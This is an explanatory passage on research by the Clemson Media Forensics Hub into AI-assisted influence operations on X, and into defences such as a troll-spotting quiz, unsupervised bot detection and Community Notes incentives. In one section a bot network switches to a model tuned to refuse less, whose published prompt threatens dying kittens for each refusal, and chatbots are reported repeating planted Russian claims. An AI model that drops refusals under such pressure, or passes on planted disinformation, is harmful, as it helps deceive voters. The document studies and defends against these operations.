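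In one kind of operation Warren described to CXOTalk, good AI would be a handicap. Platforms try to stop fake accounts from pushing hashtags into the trending list, so an operator who wants to bury a hashtag can aim fake accounts at it and wait for the platform to suppress it. This works only if the accounts are easy to catch. Warren said the Hub had seen this several times, including on Pinterest.

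Flooding a discussion with posts is a more common way to bury information, and AI helps with this. In *Old Despots, New Tricks* (2024), Wack, Linvill and Warren described at least 464 accounts on X that supported Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, before the July 2024 election. VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) reports that the accounts had posted 650,000 messages since January, about 1,400 each. About 52 percent of the messages concerned the conflict in neighboring Congo, and 16 percent attacked Kagame's critics. When journalists published an investigation into the death of a Rwandan reporter, the accounts flooded discussion of it with praise for the government and unrelated chatter.

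Earlier networks of this sort exposed themselves by posting identical text. This one used ChatGPT to vary the wording, which makes posts harder for X's software to flag, as Africa Confidential notes. But the operators carelessly left their ChatGPT instructions in some posts. Wack explained in allAfrica (2024) that such mistakes let the Hub track the accounts.

The Hub described the network as aligned with Kagame's party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. VOA went further and blamed his government. Starting from the Hub's report, OpenAI found and banned ChatGPT accounts that originated in Rwanda, but OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) links them only to "individuals in Rwanda". None of the posts OpenAI examined had more than nine replies, likes or shares, though low engagement may not matter much to an operation trying to bury other people's posts.

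### Accounts without an audience

Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, found another network that year, with at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times, mostly in support of Republicans. The accounts posed as ordinary conservatives and only replied to other people's posts. Many replies were about sports, probably as camouflage. Linvill and Warren think the aim was to make candidates look more popular than they were, as yard signs do.

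Prompt leaks again revealed how the network operated. In May 2024, one account replied to a senator by introducing itself as an OpenAI language model. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. The network's replies sometimes mentioned saving kittens, which puzzled the researchers until they matched the phrase to instructions that Dolphin's creator had published, telling the model that a kitten would die every time it refused.

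The accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, and the network received roughly one like or repost for every 23 posts. A typical reply still got several dozen views because it appeared under a real person's post. The network backed losing candidates in two Republican primaries. Linvill and Warren could not say who ran it, but they thought it was probably a domestic campaign, because the technical skill and number of accounts made a lone enthusiast unlikely and the mixture of races and issues did not look like a foreign state's work. The case therefore shows what AI can do on a small budget, but is only weak evidence about state operations.

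*A New Brood* (2026), by Hub researcher Ella Murray, Linvill and Warren, describes a network of 130 X accounts whose likely source is China. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that 62 posed as Americans, 41 as Filipinos and 27 as Australians. Operators had stolen the Australian accounts from real people. The accounts posted about local events and occasionally praised life in China. In November 2025, all three groups promoted corruption accusations against the Philippine president.

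Murray and colleagues linked the accounts to Green Cicada, a network of at least 5,000 AI-run accounts that CyberCX (2024), an Australian security firm, had exposed two years earlier. The phrasing, post lengths and use of hashtags were similar. Eight accounts also carried information pointing directly to China, such as a label showing they used X's Chinese Android app. The researchers thought the network very likely came from China, but could not prove that the government controlled it. This network got little engagement too, and X suspended it after the report, according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026).

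DC Weekly and all three of these networks leaked parts of their prompts. A network that proofreads its posts is harder to find, so these cases don't show that AI networks in general are clumsy or ineffective. Warren told CXOTalk that DC Weekly's operators missed a leak in perhaps half a percent to 1 percent of cases. At 94 articles a day, even the lower rate would produce a leak about every two days, so a large operation has to be very careful to leave no trace, though a small or well-run one might manage it.

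### Hungary, where Russia bought its reach

Storm-1516, the campaign behind DC Weekly, used different methods for Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election. In *Hungary for more?*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) identified fabricated news outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. They do not mention AI in their summary of the campaign's methods.

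Defense One's *Orbán’s loss won’t stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they’re beatable* (2026) describes 11 false stories that the Hub found, mostly attacks on the opposition leader, Péter Magyar. One was that he had used a humanitarian trip to Ukraine to divert $16.7 million in European aid. The Hub also found 36 TikTok accounts, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers, that had posted only marketing content until January 2026 and then turned to politics. Their content connected them to Storm-1516, but that does not establish who paid for or ordered the posts.

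A language model can write 130,000 replies for bots on X, but it cannot supply people who want to read them, and accounts with 24 followers have to reply to other people's posts to reach an audience. In Hungary, by contrast, the Russians seem to have acquired an existing audience. If attention is what limits these operations, making text easier to produce helps them only to a point.

AI-generated content was common in the Hungarian campaign, but it came mainly from Hungarians. Monitors cited by Defense One found that the governing party, Fidesz, and its allies produced the most. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), by EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, found that the Russian campaigns had limited reach compared with domestic disinformation. Magyar won, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without the Russian stories.

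### Attack and defense

Warren is less pessimistic about AI than much of this evidence might suggest. He told CXOTalk that it helps propagandists work faster, reword one message many ways and tailor it to different readers. But he said that "for every advantage that AI offers the offensive player, there is a mirrored advantage" for the defender. For example, researchers can use a model to detect that a thousand differently worded texts carry the same message. Analysts could also use a model to identify the slant a site's articles share, without waiting for a leaked prompt or spending the hundreds of hours it would once have taken to read them all by hand.

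Warren's condition was that defenders invest as heavily as attackers, who have strong incentives to invest. Even defenders with equally good tools can still respond too late. Citing Wack's research, Warren said that a fact-check takes three or four times as long to appear as a false claim takes to complete about three-quarters of its spread.

The uses of AI that Warren described in 2024 mostly involve producing and targeting messages. By the 2026 midterms, planted stories could also end up in chatbots' answers. In October, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. The Cartier story had needed a paid article on a Nigerian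 news site to make it look respectable.

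## Tests of defences against false accounts and false claims

Besides tracking influence operations, Warren has helped test several ways of resisting them. The simplest is to teach people to recognise false accounts.

### A quiz about trolls

The Hub's Spot the Troll quiz, released in 2020, asks users whether each of eight social media profiles belongs to a real person or to the IRA. After each answer, it points out telling details, such as a lack of personal information or a young, attractive face in the profile picture. Warren told Clemson News that journalists have guidelines for putting news in context, while a random person on Twitter has none.

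Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023), in *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, tested the quiz on 2,847 American adults. A group of 1,910 matched the national population on age, gender, region, ethnicity and party, and the other 937 were 60 or older. The researchers randomly assigned each person to spend at least seven minutes either taking the quiz or playing the video game Snake. Everyone then judged eight unfamiliar Twitter accounts. Four belonged to real people who had given permission, and four were trolls that Twitter had attributed to the Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan government.

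Quiz takers judged an average of 4.25 of the eight accounts correctly and Snake players 3.82, while tossing a coin would average four. The comparison is a little unfair to participants because they could also answer "not sure", which counted as wrong, but the accounts were clearly hard to judge.

The quiz made people better at spotting trolls and worse at recognizing real people.

| Average out of four accounts | Snake | Quiz |
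|---|---|---|
| Trolls correctly identified | 1.97 | 2.62 |
| Real accounts correctly identified | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| Real accounts called trolls | 1.50 | 1.95 |

The last row comes from a "discernment" score, the number of trolls a person caught minus the number of real accounts they called trolls. It rose from 0.47 to 0.67, so the quiz did more than make people suspicious of everyone. But half the accounts in the test were trolls, and trolls are rare on a real platform. If they made up 1 percent of accounts and the rates in the table still held, then for every 1,000 accounts people judged, the quiz would help them catch one or two more trolls but lead them to wrongly suspect about 110 more real people. Those mistakes would do little harm if people only hesitated before retweeting, but more if they accused strangers of working for Russia.

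Quiz takers rated false headlines as slightly less reliable than Snake players did, and rated real ones about the same. They were also less confident that they could recognize false accounts, as the quiz's designers had intended. Lees and colleagues had expected the quiz to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but it did not. Older people and Republicans scored lower on average, but the quiz raised their accuracy about as much as other people's.

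Lees and colleagues also followed 505 Twitter users who had posted their quiz scores in the fall of 2020. Retweets fell by about 26 percent between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, adjusting for how busy Twitter was each day, but original tweets did not clearly change. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because these users chose to take the quiz and post about it. It also does not show whether they became choosier about what they retweeted. Retweets of accounts that later disappeared from Twitter, a rough sign of low quality, showed no clear change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 26 percent fall.

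The experiment measured people's judgment right after the quiz, so it cannot show how long the improvement lasts. The trolls it used were active in 2017, before language models could write their posts. The results apply to the older version of the quiz, which the Hub updated in September 2025, according to Clemson University.

### Detecting operations without known examples

Detection software usually learns from accounts already identified as false, so it is little help when a new operation behaves differently. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) presents a method that needs no such examples. Like Warren's "objects of influence", it focuses on what an operation is trying to promote.

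The analyst first collects posts on a topic and checks each account for five warning signs:

- a profile with no description
- fewer than 100 tweets
- text that several accounts have duplicated
- unusual posting software
- an average of more than 100 tweets a day

Many genuine people show one of these warning signs, and many use any given hashtag, so the software searches for hashtags whose users show a sign unusually often and keeps the 40 most suspicious. The ranking takes into account the amount of evidence, so a hashtag with 100 suspicious users out of 200 ranks above one with one out of two.

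The software then sorts the accounts into one very large group, which behaves like the public as a whole, and a few small groups with their own mixtures of signs and hashtags. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(group | signs, hashtags) ∝ P(signs, hashtags | group) × P(group)

An account probably belongs to a group if its behavior is typical of that group, but placing an account in a very small group takes a lot of evidence. In one Chinese operation about Xinjiang, for example, 98 percent of the accounts had no profile description and 93 percent used #xinjiang, compared with 21 and 12 percent of other accounts discussing the region. If the two features are unrelated within each group, the combination is about 36 times as common inside the operation as outside it. But only about three accounts in 1,000 belonged to the operation, so an account with both features would still have only about a 10 percent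 chance of being one of them. The full method can do better because it uses all five signs and 40 hashtags.

Smith and his co-authors tested the method on four topics where Twitter had identified false accounts. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are false, and recall is the share of all false accounts that the method flags. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of all accounts that are false.

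| | Xinjiang, 2021 | Hong Kong, 2020 | US election debates, 2020 | Black Lives Matter, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | China | China | Iran | Russia (IRA) |
| False accounts | about 1,300 of 450,000 | 2,100 of 970,000 | 59 of 110,000 | 121 of 69,800 |
| Random guessing | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Warning signs only | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Hashtags only | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
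| Both | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Same model, given the answers | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best on every topic. The journal version, *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2025), reports that the method also did much better than two existing ones that need no examples.

The results for Xinjiang are excellent. For Black Lives Matter, the method did 76 times better than guessing, but a score of 0.13 still means most accounts it flagged would usually be genuine. Smith and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset or badly suited warning signs may explain the weaker results. The signs suit low-effort, hastily made accounts, and the IRA put more work into its accounts. Its Left Trolls averaged far more than 100 tweets each, so a check for accounts with fewer than 100 would miss many of them.

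The method is most likely to flag genuine users wrongly when they resemble each other. New activists who join a platform for the same cause may have bare profiles and use the same few hashtags, and the method cannot directly tell them from a troll network. An analyst can require a higher probability before flagging anyone, but will then miss more trolls. Smith and colleagues present the method as a way to shorten the list of accounts a person must examine, so a platform that suspended everyone on the list would be misusing it.

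The scores could be too low or too high. The test counts any troll that Twitter missed as a genuine user, which makes the method look worse than it is. But the trolls Twitter caught may have been easier to catch, which would make the method look better than it is.

The Hub has also built the Foreign Influence Network Detector, a detection platform that looks for statistical anomalies around particular hashtags, keywords or websites. It won second place and $100,000 in a 2024 contest run by two Defense Department innovation offices, according to Clemson News' *Media Forensics Hub wins second place in Cyber Innovators Challenge*. Warren and Linvill have a US patent application, number 19/330,697, which Warren's Clemson profile lists as "System and method for social media authenticity analysis and coordinated influence detection". The title fits this work but does not show which of the Hub's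 methods the application covers.

### Why volunteers skip the hard cases

Catching false accounts does not correct false claims, many of which come from real people. X leaves much of the correcting to volunteers, who write Community Notes and rate each other's. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a public note cuts further reposts of a post by about 46 percent, but most proposed notes never become public.

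Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, offer an economic explanation for some of these failures. Rating a note takes effort, and the benefit goes to everyone who sees the post. In its simplest form, a volunteer bothers to rate a note if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that this one rating decides whether the note appears, b is how much the volunteer cares about that, and c is the effort of checking the claim. With many raters, p is tiny, and each can reasonably leave the job to somebody else. If everyone does that, the note stays hidden. The problem should be worst for claims that are hard to check, because c is higher. Warren's overworked contracting officers cut back on drafting for a similar reason, although they at least were paid to do it.

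The study covers 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 through June 2025. A volunteer had proposed a note calling each post misleading. The researchers recruited 382 American adults to rate, on five-point scales, how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Two of them rated each post, without seeing the note.

Only 6.9 percent of the posts had received a public note. The rate was 9.3 percent for posts rated easiest to check and 5.0 percent for those rated hardest. After adjusting for likes, reposts and followers, each extra point of difficulty cut the odds of a public note by about 19 percent (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.71 to 0.91). People found claims that were harder to check more believable. Posts that were both hard to check and fairly believable, and so most likely to fool someone, received notes least often, at 4.6 percent.

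Hard claims might fail to get notes because volunteers disagree about them or because volunteers avoid them. Disagreement would bring these notes plenty of ratings, with more of them negative. Wack and colleagues found that hard claims attracted as many proposed notes as easy ones, but fewer ratings. The leading note on a post received 69 ratings on average, and each point of difficulty lowered that number by about 6.5. "Helpful" ratings fell by about 5.1, while the fall of 1.3 in "not helpful" ratings could have been due to chance.

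This is good evidence against the idea that hard claims start more arguments, but it is less conclusive about whether volunteers were lazy. If they were simply skipping notes on hard claims, both kinds of rating should fall by about the same proportion, but "helpful" ratings fell by about 14 percent of their average and "not helpful" ones by about 4 percent. The notes on harder claims may have been slightly worse, since they had fewer links and raters more often said they missed key points. Wack and colleagues reply that hard claims also take more effort to write about, and that these differences in quality were small. A note that becomes public can also attract more ratings afterward, so some of the missing ratings could be a result of a note's failure to become public, not its cause.

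The team checked whether the harder claims were more often true, which would have justified volunteers in holding back. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 research every post and used GPT-5 for the doubtful cases. GPT classified about 72 percent of the posts as false and 17 percent as true, and the harder posts were not clearly more likely to be true. It also took longer on the harder posts, averaging 77 seconds for the hardest third and 66 for the easiest, which suggests that the survey ratings reflect a real difference in difficulty.

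The two people who rated each post agreed only weakly about its difficulty. Random disagreement usually makes an effect look smaller, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate. A more serious limitation is that none of these people was chosen from among Community Notes raters, who may have more practice and find different claims hard. The study also covers only vaccines, which Wack and colleagues chose because people care about them. They expect volunteers to make even less effort on duller subjects, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

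They propose that platforms send believable claims that attract few ratings to professional fact-checkers, give volunteers more credit for rating notes on difficult claims, and alert experienced raters when a note stalls. X has begun sending such alerts for some notes. The team roughly estimates that removing the penalty for difficulty would have prevented about 58,000 reposts of the posts in the sample.

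Extra credit for hard cases is the riskiest of the three. Wack and colleagues point out that nobody evaluates the ratings, so a platform cannot easily tell careful ratings from hasty ones. If it gives extra credit for hard cases, some volunteers will rate them without checking the claims. Sending claims to professionals avoids that problem, but professionals are expensive, and platforms adopted volunteer systems partly because there were never enough of them.

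### Fact-checks and chatbots

Language models learn from text published online, so professional fact-checks may influence them as well as human readers. Wack, Vogel, Pipal and Warren tested this in a preprint, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*. They asked four leading models about 63 fabricated stories from eight documented influence operations and collected 2,268 responses, an average of nine per model for each story.

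The models correctly rejected the story in 81 percent of responses and repeated it as true in 3 percent. The other 16 percent would have left a user unsure whether the story was true. When at least one certified fact-checking organization had debunked a story, the models rejected it 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for stories that none had checked.

That gap is large, but fact-checkers do not choose stories at random. They tend to pick ones that are already spreading, and news coverage of a famous hoax could teach a model that it is false even without a fact-check. The overall figures also imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63 stories, which is a small group for the comparison. The models' wording is better evidence that the fact-checks themselves matter. When a correction had appeared early enough to be in a model's training data, the model tended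 to use the correction's specific vocabulary. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

If fact-checks work through training data, they cannot protect a model from a story that appears after its training ends. For a story as new as the October video about James Talarico, someone must already have written a correction, and the chatbot has to find it by searching the web.

### What Warren thinks should be done

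In 2018, Warren told Charlotte Magazine that he wondered whether platforms were wise to let people open accounts in a few minutes with only an email address. Slower sign-up would make each false account take more work to create, which matters most to operators who need hundreds of them. It would also inconvenience honest users, some of whom, such as dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Operators have since found ways to avoid sign-up by using existing accounts, such as the stolen Australian accounts in *A New Brood* and Storm-1516's former marketing accounts in Hungary.

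Warren said in 2018 that Russia's "multilateral attack" needed "a multilateral response". He credited victory in the Cold War to cooperation within the United States and with its NATO partners, and thought Russia was trying to undermine both kinds of cooperation. He doubted that NATO had a group on combating fake news and said there probably should be one. A NATO-accredited center in Riga had been studying hostile propaganda since 2014, but it does research and training and has no power to direct a joint response.

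In 2026, Warren, Wack and Alam proposed changes to Community Notes that are more specific than his earlier suggestions, which he did not withdraw. The changes would leave sign-up as it is but alter what volunteers gain from doing the difficult work. A single company could adopt them without waiting for NATO.
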